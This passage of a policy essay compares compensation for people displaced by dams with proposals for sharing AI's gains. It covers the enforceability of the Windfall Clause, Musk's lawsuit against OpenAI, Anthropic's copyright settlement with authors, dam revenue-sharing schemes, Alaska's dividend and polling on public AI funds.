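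| OpenAI's founding mission | Yes, in broad terms | State attorneys general, directors, some donors | US state and federal courts | Remedies for the charity, not payments to the public |
| OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California | Yes, in detail | California's attorney general | San Francisco Superior Court | Compliance with rules on how OpenAI is governed |
| Anthropic's offer to pay its "fair share" | Yes, without an amount | Nobody | None | Nothing |
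| Sanders's bill, if Congress passes it | Yes, for the companies' duty | The government | Federal courts | Transfer of shares to the fund |
| Anthropic's settlement with authors | Yes, with a total sum | The authors and publishers it covers | Federal court in California | Payment |

Only the settlement with authors lets the people who lost something collect money for themselves.

### Why a company might break a Windfall Clause

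Under the Windfall Clause, a company would commit by contract to give away part of any enormous profits. In a project shelved in 2023, a law student, John Bridge, studied whether English courts would enforce it. Bridge's *England & Wales & Windfalls* concludes that the usual remedies might be so weak that the clause would be practically unenforceable.

The first difficulty is damages. A court tries to put the distributor in the position it would have been in if the company had kept its promise, but it counts only losses that seemed reasonably likely when the parties signed. If a loss depends on uncertain future events, the judge estimates its probability and awards nothing for it if the chance is only "remote speculation".

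Suppose a shareholder privately believes that one division has an 80% chance of earning windfall profits. The company spins the division off to its existing shareholders as a separate company that never signed the clause, and the distributor sues before any profits appear. In the example from O'Keefe and colleagues, a single year's payment would be $488 billion, so the shareholder expects the clause to cost about $390 billion for that year. A sceptical judge who put the chance at 1% would award $4.9 billion for the same year. The distributor would also have to prove what the company knew, using documents that the company controls.

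The distributor would prefer an order of specific performance, but English judges can choose whether to grant one. They may refuse when money seems an adequate substitute, and the clause promises money. They will not grant one to a party that gave nothing in return for the promise. They also usually will not force a company to break a contract with an outsider who acted in good faith, which protects a buyer who didn't know what the division was worth.

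These points are strongest when a company breaks its promise early. Once the profits have arrived, as Bridge acknowledges, the unpaid share is an ordinary debt and a judge doesn't have to guess at future profits. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, so a lawyer would now struggle to persuade a court that very large AI profits are remote speculation, although profits above 1% of world output might still count as speculative.

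Even a company that expects to lose in court has a reason to fight. Let *D* be the payment it owes, *p* the chance that a court eventually makes it pay in full, and *L* the extra cost of fighting. Leaving aside its reputation, the company gains on average by refusing to pay if

*L* < (1 − *p*) × *D*.

If *D* is $488 billion and a court enforces the clause nine times out of ten, the company could spend up to $48.8 billion on lawyers and still expect to save money.

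Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that the clause's drafters have to work before the windfall, on a small budget, while the company can look for loopholes afterwards with trillions of dollars at stake. He imagined drafters spending $10 million to protect $10 trillion, a million times as much. Even very lopsided court cases are far less unequal. When McDonald's sued two activists for libel in 1990, it reportedly spent several million dollars, less than a thousand times the £30,000 the activists spent, and they lost on most points.

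The comparison probably exaggerates the danger, because legal spending has diminishing returns. Once one side has a few hundred excellent lawyers, the outcome depends mostly on the evidence and the judge. Governments would also be richer in such an economy and could pay for the losers' lawyers if they chose to.

Cullen O'Keefe, who led the work on the clause, answered Leike with a list of repairs borrowed from ordinary finance:

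- A single recipient, or very few, so that somebody has a large enough stake to sue.
- A term that makes the company pay the legal costs of anyone who enforces the clause.
- The covenants that lenders put in loan agreements, for instance on how the company keeps its accounts and where it is based.
- Turning the right to the payments into a security that investors can buy and sell.

The last repair, selling part of the future payments to investors, may be the most useful. An investor who had paid $1 billion for a share would have the money and the motive to sue, and the distributor would have cash before anybody knew whether the company would pay as promised. But investors would pay little for a right they thought a court wouldn't enforce, so the other terms have to make it enforceable first.

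Bridge suggests further changes, such as letting a panel of experts decide how likely the windfall was, and requiring the company to give notice before it transfers its AI, so that the distributor has time to seek an injunction. A promise of shares would also be easier to enforce than a promise of cash, because English courts are more willing to order delivery of something the claimant can't buy elsewhere. Anybody can now buy ordinary Anthropic shares on the stock market, so a clause would have to define a special class of shares.

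Publicity creates another risk. Bridge thinks it unlikely, but possible, that British regulators would treat a loudly advertised, industry-wide clause as coordination between competitors. They could then declare it void and fine the companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover. But in the model by Bova and colleagues, the clause makes the AI race safer only if every competitor signs. Bridge recommends asking the regulator for an opinion beforehand, which would cost little.

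None of these repairs would directly help a translator who lost her clients. The distributor holds the right to sue, so she would depend on it choosing to spend the money on people like her.

### Who can hold OpenAI to its mission

When OpenAI's founders set it up as a charity, they declared that its technology would benefit the public and that it was not organised for anyone's private gain. If its leaders have abandoned that purpose, someone needs to be able to challenge them in court.

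Members of the public generally can't sue a charity's leaders for neglecting its purpose. Usually only its other directors and the state attorney general can, the Brooklyn law professor Brakman Reiser explains in *Does Elon Musk's Lawsuit Against OpenAI Have Merit* (2024). This limit protects charities from rivals and cranks, who could otherwise overwhelm them with lawsuits. It also leaves enforcement to officials with few staff, who may hesitate to take on several billionaires at once. In the same article, the Georgetown law professor Anupam Chander points out another weakness: OpenAI's promises were loosely worded. Its founding certificate said only that it would "seek to open source technology" when applicable, and it could argue that free access to ChatGPT already benefits the public.

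Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, sued in August 2024. Brakman Reiser thought he was the wrong person to bring such a case, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers disagreed. In her January 2026 ruling, published as FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, she held that California law lets donors enforce a charitable trust, as it does the attorney general, fellow trustees and others with a special interest. She also found enough evidence for a trial. Cofounder Greg Brockman and chief executive Sam Altman had assured Musk of their commitment to the nonprofit, and Brockman afterwards wrote in his private notes that if they changed the structure three months later, "then it was a lie".

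The three-week trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did not settle whether anyone had broken a promise. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that on 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue from when he knew, or should have known, what was happening, so his claim failed if that date fell before August 2021. Musk said he found out in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion, while OpenAI pointed out that it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk announced an appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026), though the judge suggested that it would be difficult.

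Musk wanted the damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm, as Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported, so a victory would not have put money directly in the public's hands. He also wanted Altman removed from the board. His expert had traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations.

The time limit on legal claims matters to anyone drafting a promise to compensate people for losses from AI. OpenAI changed gradually, and losses from AI may also come gradually, with fees falling a little every year. If the time limit runs from when a person should have noticed the harm, many people will miss the deadline while still hoping things will improve. A drafter can avoid this by having the time limit run from a public event, such as the date a payment is due.

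The remaining possible enforcers are the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, legally represents the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit, who are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She and her Californian colleague, Rob Bonta, used their power to oppose OpenAI's reorganisation in 2025. Their pressure led OpenAI to give up its plan to remove the nonprofit's control over the business. Like the Cree in 1974, they got their terms while the other side still needed something from them.

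The result in California was a signed agreement, the Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which does well on the four questions. The San Francisco Superior Court decides disputes, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's mission or control. It must also pay the reasonable cost of experts the attorney general hires to review such a change, which partly answers Brakman Reiser's worry about officials without resources.

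But the terms of OpenAI's deal with California concern control, safety committees and the location of the headquarters, and promise the public no payment. They provide for notice of a change, which is weaker than a veto. Experts and advocates interviewed for CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) worried that the nonprofit's control would be only nominal.

Outsiders can petition these offices, as a coalition did in the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re OpenAI's Violations of Charitable Trust*, but an attorney general can refuse. California's office declined to join Musk's lawsuit because it saw no compelling public interest in doing so, PYMNTS reported. In *Judge plants a legal time bomb under OpenAI*, the nonprofit lawyer Rose Chan Loui thought a judge could appoint someone to speak for the public if an attorney general failed to act for political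 reasons, but no judge has done this for OpenAI. The two attorneys general also answer only to voters in Delaware and California, although the beneficiaries are all of humanity.

### The authors who held a registered right

Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued Anthropic in August 2024 for downloading pirated copies of their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training an AI model on lawfully bought books was fair use, which US copyright law allows without payment, but that building a library from pirate sites was not. Only the piracy claims went ahead. Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, and another judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026 (Authors Guild, *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement*, 2026).

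To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent. Its owner also had to have registered the copyright in the United States within five years of publication and before Anthropic downloaded the book, according to Writer Beware's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. The final list held 482,460 works, and Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reported that owners had claimed payment for 440,490 of them, or 91.3%. The payment was about $3,000 per work, usually shared between author and publisher.

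The authors did not have to prove how much income they had lost. US copyright law lets a court award between $750 and $150,000 for each registered work that somebody wilfully copies. For the whole list, that comes to between $362 million and $72 billion, so Anthropic had a strong reason to settle even if it thought it had a fair chance of winning. The objectors who called $1.5 billion too little were thinking of the upper figure. The judge answered that a trial might have left the authors with nothing, and that higher courts might have struck down an award of many billions.

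The settlement is also set to pay quickly by the standards of resettlement. TAA's *Next Steps in Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2026) reported that the authors' lawyers had scheduled a first payment of about $2,203.56 per work for no later than 15 November 2026. The money would come from roughly $1.08 billion held in escrow, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz Class Counsels says payouts on or before Nov. 15* (2026). Anthropic owes the last $450 million, with interest, by September 2027. On that schedule, the first payments would come 27 months after the lawsuit began, whereas the Three Affiliated Tribes waited 43 years for their further award.

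The process has had faults that also occur in resettlement. Hershberger (2026), in *Widespread Problems as Authors Receive Anthropic Settlement Notices*, described trouble with the notices, and the first payment covered only works whose owners all agreed on how to divide the money. A court-appointed official settles the other cases. Writers whose books were not registered in time got nothing from the fund, much like farmers who hold land by custom and have no title deed. Owners of unlisted books keep their claims, but without timely registration they can't ask for the fixed sums and would have to prove their losses or the company's gains.

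The settlement pays for copying books without permission, but not for losing work to AI, the harm that worries most workers. It leaves authors free to sue over what the models produce. A translator who held a registered copyright in one of the listed translations could receive her share of $3,000 for it. She would get nothing for the clients who now use a chatbot instead, because the law gives her no property right in her clients. Most American employees have no property right in their jobs either.

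Workers can win contractual rights while employers still need their labour. Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won terms that limit how studios may use AI. Their union can enforce those terms, usually through arbitration before a private judge. But few translators or call-centre workers belong to a union that could shut down an industry.

For everyone else, the right would have to come from a law that, like copyright, defined the group, fixed the sum and required no proof of what caused the loss. Unemployment insurance already works roughly like this, and a laid-off employee can appeal a refused claim. Anthropic's proposal to extend benefits automatically when unemployment reaches set rates would fit that model if Congress wrote it as an entitlement. Sanders's bill would not fit, because it leaves the payments to later votes.

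A right created by an ordinary law lasts only until legislators change it. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the US Supreme Court held that workers who had paid Social Security taxes for years had no contractual right to their pensions, and that Congress could change the terms. The Cree have stronger protection, because the constitution prevents Quebec's legislature from simply repealing their agreement. Anthropic can't cancel its debt to the authors either, because a court has entered judgment.

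## Paying for decades: revenue shares, funds and the bodies that run them

Most displaced families get a fixed sum, as the authors who settled with Anthropic did, and that money runs out. Suppose a dam authority paid a couple $12,000 for their land and house, and another $9,000 for ten years of lost income. If they invested the $9,000 at 5% and drew $900 a year, it would last about 14 years. The dam may run for fifty years or more, long enough for their children to have families to feed.

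### Four ways to share a dam's income

A continuing share pays people for as long as the dam earns money. It usually takes one of four forms:

- A royalty is a percentage of the value of the power the dam sells.
- A levy is a fixed charge on each unit of electricity.
- Equity is part ownership of the company, and so a part of whatever profit remains after it has paid its costs and its lenders.
- A community trust holds money or shares for a whole district and spends the returns there.

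Royalties, levies and equity that pay the same amount in an ordinary year can pay very different amounts in other years. For example, a dam might sell 500 million kilowatt-hours a year at 6 cents each, earning $30 million, and have fixed costs of $24 million.

| Share | Ordinary year | Drought: 30% less power | Power price 30% lower | Power price doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royalty of 3% of sales | $900,000 | $630,000 | $630,000 | $1,800,000 |
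| Levy of 0.18 cents per unit | $900,000 | $630,000 | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| 15% of the equity | $900,000 | Nothing | Nothing | $5,400,000 |

A family that needs the money for food is safer with the royalty or the levy than with equity. Equity suits people who can wait, but it is the easiest to manipulate, because a company can understate its profit more easily than the electricity it produces. Inflation erodes the levy unless somebody keeps raising it.

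The Chinese researchers Guoqing Shi and Kai Shang propose treating a family's farmland as an equity investment in the dam. Their scheme, described in *Improving Post-Relocation Support for People Resettled by Infrastructure Development* (2021), would value the land and give the family certificates that pay an annual income.

Five schemes already in operation differ in all of these respects.

| Scheme | Legal basis | What it pays | Who decides how to spend it |
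|---|---|---|---|
| China's post-relocation support | National rules of 2006 | 600 yuan per person per year for 20 years | Government, as cash or village projects |
| Three Gorges development fund, China | Regulations of 1993, revised in 2001 | Part of the dam's revenue | Government |
| Columbia Basin Trust, Canada | Provincial law of 1995 | Returns on C$321 million of public money | A board of 12 local residents |
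| Lesotho Highlands compensation | Treaty of 1986 and national rules | Yearly grain or cash, for up to 50 years | The project authority |
| Brazil's hydropower royalty | Constitution of 1988 and law of 1989 | 7% of the assessed value of the power | Mainly municipal and state governments |

### Twenty years of payments in China

China's reservoirs of the 1950s to 1980s left many displaced people poor. In 1986 the government began to spend part of its income from electricity and water on repairing the damage. It reformed the system in 2006, after criticising its own first attempts, and included people displaced by the old dams. The money comes from a nationwide surcharge on electricity.

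The surcharge can be tiny because so many people pay it. If all 22.8 million people in the higher estimate of those displaced by China's dams had qualified, the support would have cost 13.7 billion yuan a year, or about 0.005 yuan for each kilowatt-hour China used in 2006. Because the surcharge is national, each person gets the same 600 yuan a year whether or not their own dam makes money.

The flat rate of 600 yuan was about a sixth of the average rural income in 2006 but less than 3% by 2024. For people who had moved before July 2006, the twenty years of payments ended in June 2026.

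*Improving Post-Relocation Support* cites an evaluation that gives six reasons for China's better results, including long-term support, changes in policy and public participation in planning. Hohai University in Nanjing, a centre of Chinese resettlement research, helped to pay for the journal issue that the article introduces, so the article is not a fully independent source.

The evidence from the Three Gorges Dam is more independent. The dam displaced more than 1.1 million people, and its development fund spent turbine revenue on production, living standards, education, health, subsidies for resettled people, and help for the poor, elderly and disabled. *Following resettled people over time* (2017) reports a 2004 survey of 521 displaced households, 351 of which the researchers reached again in 2012. By 2003, average incomes had fallen below their earlier level in every group. By 2011 they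 had risen sharply, and at one rural site the increase was 440% after inflation.

If the research had stopped in 2004, it would have recorded a failure. Yet in 2011 households were still much more likely than before the move to say they did not have enough food. More households were in debt than in 2003, and more lived mainly on pensions and subsidies. People who had moved from farms to towns fared worst, because they now had to buy food they used to grow.

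The survey can't show how much of the recovery came from the fund, because China's economy was booming at the same time. However, the displaced households also gained ground on residents of Yichang, the nearest large city. The researchers relied on people's memories of their incomes before the move. They also surveyed only two counties in Hubei province, while most of the displaced people lived upstream in Chongqing.

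### A trust, an annual payment and a royalty

In the 1960s and 1970s, Canada built three dams in British Columbia under a treaty with the United States, displacing about 2,300 people. Residents began to organise for a share of the benefits in the early 1990s, and in 1995 the province created the Columbia Basin Trust, giving it C$276 million to invest in power stations and a C$45 million endowment. The trust co-owns several hydropower stations with a provincial company and spends tens of millions of dollars a year on housing, jobs, the environment and community projects.

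Local governments and the Ktunaxa Nation Council, which represents an Indigenous people of the region, nominate half of the trust's board. The law also says that the trust must not relieve governments of their duties in the region, so that they can't use its grants as an excuse to cut spending. The trust has survived changes of government for three decades. But it funds the region as a whole, and it was created about thirty years too late for many of the people who lost their farms.

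Lesotho chose to make direct payments to the people its highland dams harmed. It sells water from the dams to South Africa, and the treaty between the two countries requires the project authority to keep affected communities at a living standard "not inferior to that obtaining at the time of first disturbance". Households that lost fields could choose annual compensation, and communities that lost grazing land received collective payments. According to River Resource Hub's *Learning the Lessons*, the authority paid one community, Ha Lejone, from 1998 to 2004, then stopped because the community had not accounted properly for the money.

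Asking for accounts was reasonable, since a few leaders could otherwise have kept a communal payment for themselves. But most residents had little schooling, and nobody had trained them in bookkeeping. Ha Lejone's case had been in court since 2012. In September 2015 a judge ordered the authority to pay a third of the money with interest, and the rest once the community had an accounting system. This version of events comes from campaigners who supported the community in court, but the dates alone show the weakness of annual payments, which give the payer a new chance to stop each year.

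Benefits in kind can end the same way. River Resource Hub also reports that families resettled for the Bujagali dam in Uganda expected the free electricity they had heard about in negotiations. The company later asked them to pay, and only 11 of 35 households agreed.

Brazil's royalty is harder for a company to escape, because the regulator knows how much power each large dam produces and sets the price used to value it. Municipalities whose land the reservoir floods receive a little over half of the royalty, and state and federal bodies get the rest. The law generally bars recipients from using the money to pay off debts or hire permanent staff, but it does not require them to spend it on displaced people. A family that moved to the next municipality may get nothing, even if the town it left uses the money to build a new square.

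A royalty of this kind reliably shares a dam's income with the area that receives it. Lesotho's system is meant to compensate the people who lost something, so its administrators have to identify them, pay them and settle their disputes for half a century.

### Why World Bank projects seldom share revenue

Price found that benefit-sharing has declined to a handful of World Bank projects, although other lenders and companies use it more widely. The Bank's decline is partly because its projects end soon after construction, while a revenue share begins when the turbines start and continues for decades. Bank staff are also under pressure to get loans approved, and a revenue share takes longer to negotiate than a list of payments.

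A government has its own reasons to refuse benefit-sharing. It has to give up income for longer than any minister will be in office, and often has to pass a law first. The idea is also vague. *Improving Post-Relocation Support* calls benefit-sharing a general term for "hundreds of different arrangements". *Sharing the benefits of hydropower to improve displaced people’s livelihoods*, from the London research institute IIED, says that the concept is not widely understood and that successful examples are rare.

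The best argument for sharing revenue anyway is that unresolved claims are expensive too. Skinner reports in *Sharing the benefits of large dams* that people were still filing land claims over Ghana's Akosombo dam almost fifty years after it opened. He was helping officials in Niger design a fund that would receive 2% to 3% of a new dam's hydropower revenue for as long as the dam ran. On the $30 million of sales in the example above, that would be $600,000 to $900,000 a year.

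### Who runs the programme

Scudder's survey of 50 dams also recorded which body was in charge of resettlement and whether it had enough capable staff.

| Condition | Dams | Positive outcome | Adverse outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project authority ran resettlement | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| The authority shared the task with other government units | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Major lack of staff capacity | 27 | 0 | 27 |

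If it made no difference who ran resettlement, all five successes would fall among the eight single-authority dams by chance about once in 1,200 times. That is rare enough to take seriously even if Scudder compared dozens of features and this was the most striking. The size of the effect is much less certain. With only eight cases, the true success rate under a single authority could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%. Resettlement failed at all 18 dams with shared responsibility, but the true success rate there could still be as high as 19%.

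Bias is a bigger worry than chance, because Scudder rated staffing, funding and outcomes himself. He found only eight to ten successes, so the dams with one authority, enough staff and enough money must largely be the same few dams. The tables can't show which of the three mattered, or whether all three reflect a government that took resettlement seriously.

Other research supports the finding on staff more than the finding on single authorities. The World Bank's evaluators found that public agencies mishandled or ignored resettlement in most of the eight dam projects they studied, often because the job went to an irrigation department or a power company with no training for it. The Bank's 2014 review also found that the borrower's capacity was the best predictor of good ratings. But the evaluators' best case, Shuikou in China, depended on local officials who set up fisheries and factories,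 which a power company could hardly have done alone. Skinner's later literature review still lists which institutional arrangement works best as a gap in the evidence. A drafter can reasonably conclude that one named body, with its own trained staff, should answer for the result even if others do some of the work.

Paying cash to everyone is much simpler than rebuilding farms, and one small agency can do it well. Alaska's dividend office received 666,213 applications in 2024 and paid 624,489 of them. Alaska's difficulties have been over how much to pay.

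### Alaska's dividend

Alaska created its Permanent Fund in 1976 to save part of its oil income, and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The state constitution protects the fund's principal, so legislators can spend only the earnings. The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* describes OpenAI's offer of shares as modelled on the fund. The amounts below come from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments* and, for the last two years, from news reports.

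| Year | Dividend per person | What determined it |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | $331 | Formula |
| 2008 | $2,069 | Formula |
| 2012 | $878 | Formula |
| 2015 | $2,072 | Formula |
| 2016 | $1,022 | Governor's veto |
| 2022 | $3,284 | Legislature, in a year of high oil prices |
| 2025 | $1,000 | Legislature |
| 2026 | $1,000, plus $200 for energy costs | Legislature |

Until 2015, the dividend rose and fell with the fund's investments. The formula paid out about half of the fund's average earnings over five years, so the losses of the 2008 financial crisis held dividends down until 2013. The payment then doubled in one year, when the worst year dropped out of the average. Families could not budget around such a payment, but it had not fallen because someone took their money.

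The state transferred the money every year under the formula until 2016, when oil revenue had collapsed and Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for dividends. The legislature did not override him, and three current and former legislators sued, according to Justia's summary of *Wielechowski v. Alaska*. In August 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that spending the fund's income was "subject to normal appropriation and veto budgetary processes", according to the Alaska Department of Law's *Alaska Supreme Court Upholds Governor's Veto* (2017). The formula stayed in the law, but legislators no longer had to follow it.

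They have not followed it since. Each year from 2018 the state has drawn about 5% of the fund's value to cover both dividends and other spending (Stone 2025, *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*). On a fund of $86 billion that is roughly $4.3 billion, and the 2025 dividend of $1,000, paid to some 600,000 people, took about a seventh of it. After inflation, that dividend was the smallest in the state's history, worth slightly less than the $331 paid in 1984.

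In *PFD cuts leave money on the table* (2026), the lawyer and dividend advocate Brad Keithley calculates that the formula would have paid residents about $3,900 each in 2026, so together they went without about $1.8 billion. He quotes the economist Matthew Berman, who called the cut "the most regressive tax ever proposed", because it takes the same amount from a cleaner as from a surgeon. There is also a strong case for cutting the dividend. Stone reported that paying the roughly $3,900 proposed in 2025 by Mike Dunleavy, the governor at the time, would have drained more than half of the state's main rainy-day fund, and legislators were already cutting services.

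Alaska's dividend has lasted 44 years, which supports the claim that universal payments are hard to abolish. Despite the dividend's popularity, the 2026 payment was less than a third of the amount set by the formula.

Alaska also shows that diversifying a fund's investments does not fully protect it. The Permanent Fund bought its first shares in 1983 and now has little direct exposure to oil prices. But the rest of the state's budget still depended on oil, and the state had no income tax to fall back on, so when oil revenue fell, legislators turned to the fund. The federal government has a similar weakness, because taxes on individuals' incomes and payrolls supply more than four fifths of its revenue. If AI replaced many workers, that revenue would fall just as they needed payments from an AI fund, and Congress would be tempted to spend the fund's money on the rest of the budget.

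### What the AI proposals settle

Hardly any of the 2026 proposals for public ownership of AI shares include all the rules a fund needs to last for decades.

| Proposal | Payout rule | Who would control the fund | Dependence on AI share prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Up to 5% of average value a year, if Congress votes for it | A seven-member commission holds the shares, Congress spends the money | Almost complete |
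| OpenAI's public wealth fund | None | Not settled | Partial, since it would also invest in the wider economy |
| The 5% stakes OpenAI has discussed | None | Not settled | Complete |
| Anthropic's capital accounts | Holders may withdraw money to retrain or relocate | Each holder | Depends on how many AI shares the accounts hold |

*16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026), by a scholar of sovereign wealth funds, lists questions the government would have to answer before creating a fund of AI companies' shares, including where the money would come from and what would happen if the shares fell. In a June survey, about seven in ten Americans supported a fund holding half of the AI companies' stock, so the lack of rules for such a fund may be a bigger obstacle than public opinion.

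Sanders's bill would create a large fund whose payments depend on a yearly vote, as Alaska's now do. Congress could avoid the yearly vote. Alaska's constitution bars the state from reserving most revenue for a special purpose, but the federal constitution has no such rule, and Social Security pays its benefits every month without an annual vote. A later Congress could still cut the payments, but it would have to change the law openly instead of just failing to approve the money.

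A payout rate also has to match what the investments earn. If the fund paid out 5% a year and its shares returned 3% a year after inflation, both the fund and the payments would shrink by about a third in 20 years. A crash would cut payments faster. If AI shares lost 60% of their value and stayed there, a payout based on their average value over five years would fall from Sanders's estimate of roughly $1,045 a person to about $920 in the first year and $420 by the fifth.

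The obvious remedy, selling most of the AI shares and investing broadly as Alaska did with its oil money, would weaken the main argument for owning AI shares, which is that they should be worth most if AI replaces the most workers. It would also give up votes that Sanders wants the public to have. A fund could instead keep its AI shares and hold several years of payments in safe bonds, which would at least keep a bad year on the stock market from reducing payments.

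*OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* objects that such a fund would tie the welfare of people who lost their jobs to the success of the companies that replaced them. The post also gives counterexamples to the worry that a government with a stake would hesitate to regulate. Britain promoted electric cars despite earning large tax revenues from fossil fuels, and governments tightly restrict cigarettes while taxing them.

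Taxes already give the US government an interest in AI profits. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, a 5% stake would raise its share of an extra dollar of profit from 21 cents to about 25. A 50% stake would raise it to about 60 cents. By this measure, a small stake adds little to the government's existing conflict of interest, but one like Sanders's would greatly increase it.

Voters would face the conflict too. If the commission in Sanders's bill stopped the release of a dangerous model and AI shares fell by 10% as a result, a family of four would lose about $420 a year. Even if the commission were right, it would have to defend the decision to more than 300 million people who had just become poorer. If the public instead held a 5% stake in OpenAI and Anthropic, the same family would lose less than $6.

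Norway largely avoids this problem because its oil fund invests only abroad, in companies that Norway mostly does not regulate. The United States can't do the same for AI, since the leading companies are American. Other countries can, and Schena names Canada, Britain, South Korea and Saudi Arabia among those already planning AI-focused funds. If a Philippine fund held shares in American AI companies, it would gain when those companies did well, which might be when call centres in Manila were closing. But the Philippines would have to buy the shares at the market price, with money it could otherwise spend on call centre workers now.

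## How far the comparison with dams holds for AI

A dam floods one valley to supply a whole country with power, so few people lose and many gain. At 26 of the dams in Scudder's survey, most of the displaced people were indigenous or belonged to ethnic minorities, with little influence over the governments that owed them money. Some differences between AI and dams make compensation more likely, and others make it less likely.

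### More money and more votes

The optimists' best argument is that abundance would make compensation cheap relative to the gains. US output is about $31 trillion a year. Suppose AI raised it by 30%, or $9.3 trillion, while 40 million workers each lost $50,000 a year. Replacing all of that income would cost $2 trillion, or 22% of the gain. If only 10 million workers lost that much, it would cost 5% of the gain. In a country that much richer, even mild goodwill could be enough to fund generous compensation. AI would also make some things cheaper for everyone, including the people it put out of work, whereas families who moved for a dam often never got its electricity.

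This improves the odds, but by less than one might expect from the arithmetic, because payers have often withheld sums they could easily afford. The further award Congress made to the Three Affiliated Tribes in 1992 was about a ten-thousandth of that year's federal spending. Congress could always have paid it but had no pressing reason to.

Elections could give governments a reason to compensate people who lose work to AI. Dam authorities did not have to worry about losing an election in the valley. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a newsletter essay from May 2026, cites estimates that each extra percentage point of unemployment reduces the vote share of the president's party by about one point. People who keep their jobs react too, because they judge the economy by how their friends and neighbours are doing. Compensation seems to soften the reaction. Research described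 in Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) found that in the 2004 US election, voters punished the governing party more for job losses caused by foreign competition than for other job losses. The difference was especially large where the government had refused more of the workers' claims for help.

However, this only helps if the losses are widespread when politicians decide. Ten million people are about 6% of the US labour force. If AI replaced translators first, then illustrators, then accountants, each group would be a small minority when it lost its work, and everybody else would enjoy cheaper services. Forecasts of total losses also vary widely. Free Systems reports that economists in one survey expected unemployment of about 6% in 2030 even if AI advanced rapidly, while Amodei has warned of 10% to 20% within five years. In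 Amodei's scenario, the losers and their families would be hard for any government to ignore.

### What seven in ten Americans agreed to

Americans already seem to like the idea of sharing AI's gains. In July, *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* (Diamant, 2026) reported that nearly seven in ten supported making AI companies give half of their stock to a public fund. The figure comes from Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which polled 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June. Half were asked whether they supported or opposed a senator's proposed law requiring AI companies to give "50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". The other half were asked a version that named Bernie Sanders.

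| Answer | "A Senator" | Senator Bernie Sanders |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 21% | 24% |
| Somewhat support | 48% | 40% |
| Somewhat oppose | 20% | 21% |
| Strongly oppose | 12% | 15% |

The polling firm Verasight sponsored the survey itself (Verasight, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026). The fall from 69% to 64% could be chance, since about 845 people answered each version and the margin of error is around four points. Among Republicans, support fell from 59% to 48% when the question named Sanders (Verasight, *What do Americans from both parties agree on?*, 2026).

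The question offered no "don't know" option and did not mention any drawbacks. Other surveys suggest that Americans' support for sharing the gains is solid but their support for public ownership is weaker:

- Earlier in June, Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) found that 39.9% of adults chose a tax on AI companies, paid out as a dividend, when they could tick any of seven ideas. It was the most popular of the seven.
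- JUST Capital found that 65% thought everyone should benefit financially from the wealth AI companies generate. Nearly every group's first choice was cash from a tax on AI profits.
- CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) describes a larger test, in which people read short arguments for and against each of 79 policies. Afterwards, 61 still had more supporters than opponents, but training and other help for workers did better than public ownership. CSAIP itself wants the gains from AI to reach all Americans.

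Popularity is also a poor guide to what Congress will do. For years, more than eight in ten Americans have told pollsters they want background checks on all gun sales, but Congress has not required them. Free Systems cites a Fox News poll from the spring of 2026 in which at most 1% of voters named AI as the country's most important issue. Polls in favor of such a law therefore improve its odds only slightly for now, though they show politicians that proposing it would be fairly safe.

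### Scattered losers, fast change and a distant payer

People in a valley can see who is building the dam, and living near each other makes it easier to act together, as the villagers who camped at Pak Mun did. A translator who loses her clients one at a time may not know whether AI is to blame or that others are in the same position. New York State has tried to identify layoffs caused by AI by adding a checkbox to the notices that employers must file before large layoffs, as OnLabor's *How Trade Displacement History Can Prepare for AI Displacement Now* explains. But the state relies on employers' own answers, and clients who drop a freelancer don't file a notice. A promise to compensate only people who lose from AI is therefore less likely to be kept than a promise to people displaced by a dam. A payment to everyone, or to everyone out of work, avoids the need to identify who lost because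 of AI.

Speed is another disadvantage for people who lose work to AI. A large dam takes years to build, which gives the authority time for a census and families time to organise. A company can replace a call centre with software much faster than a legislature can design a compensation programme. The United States set up a fund in 1993 for communities that lost jobs to trade with Mexico and Canada, and the fund took more than three years to start paying out.

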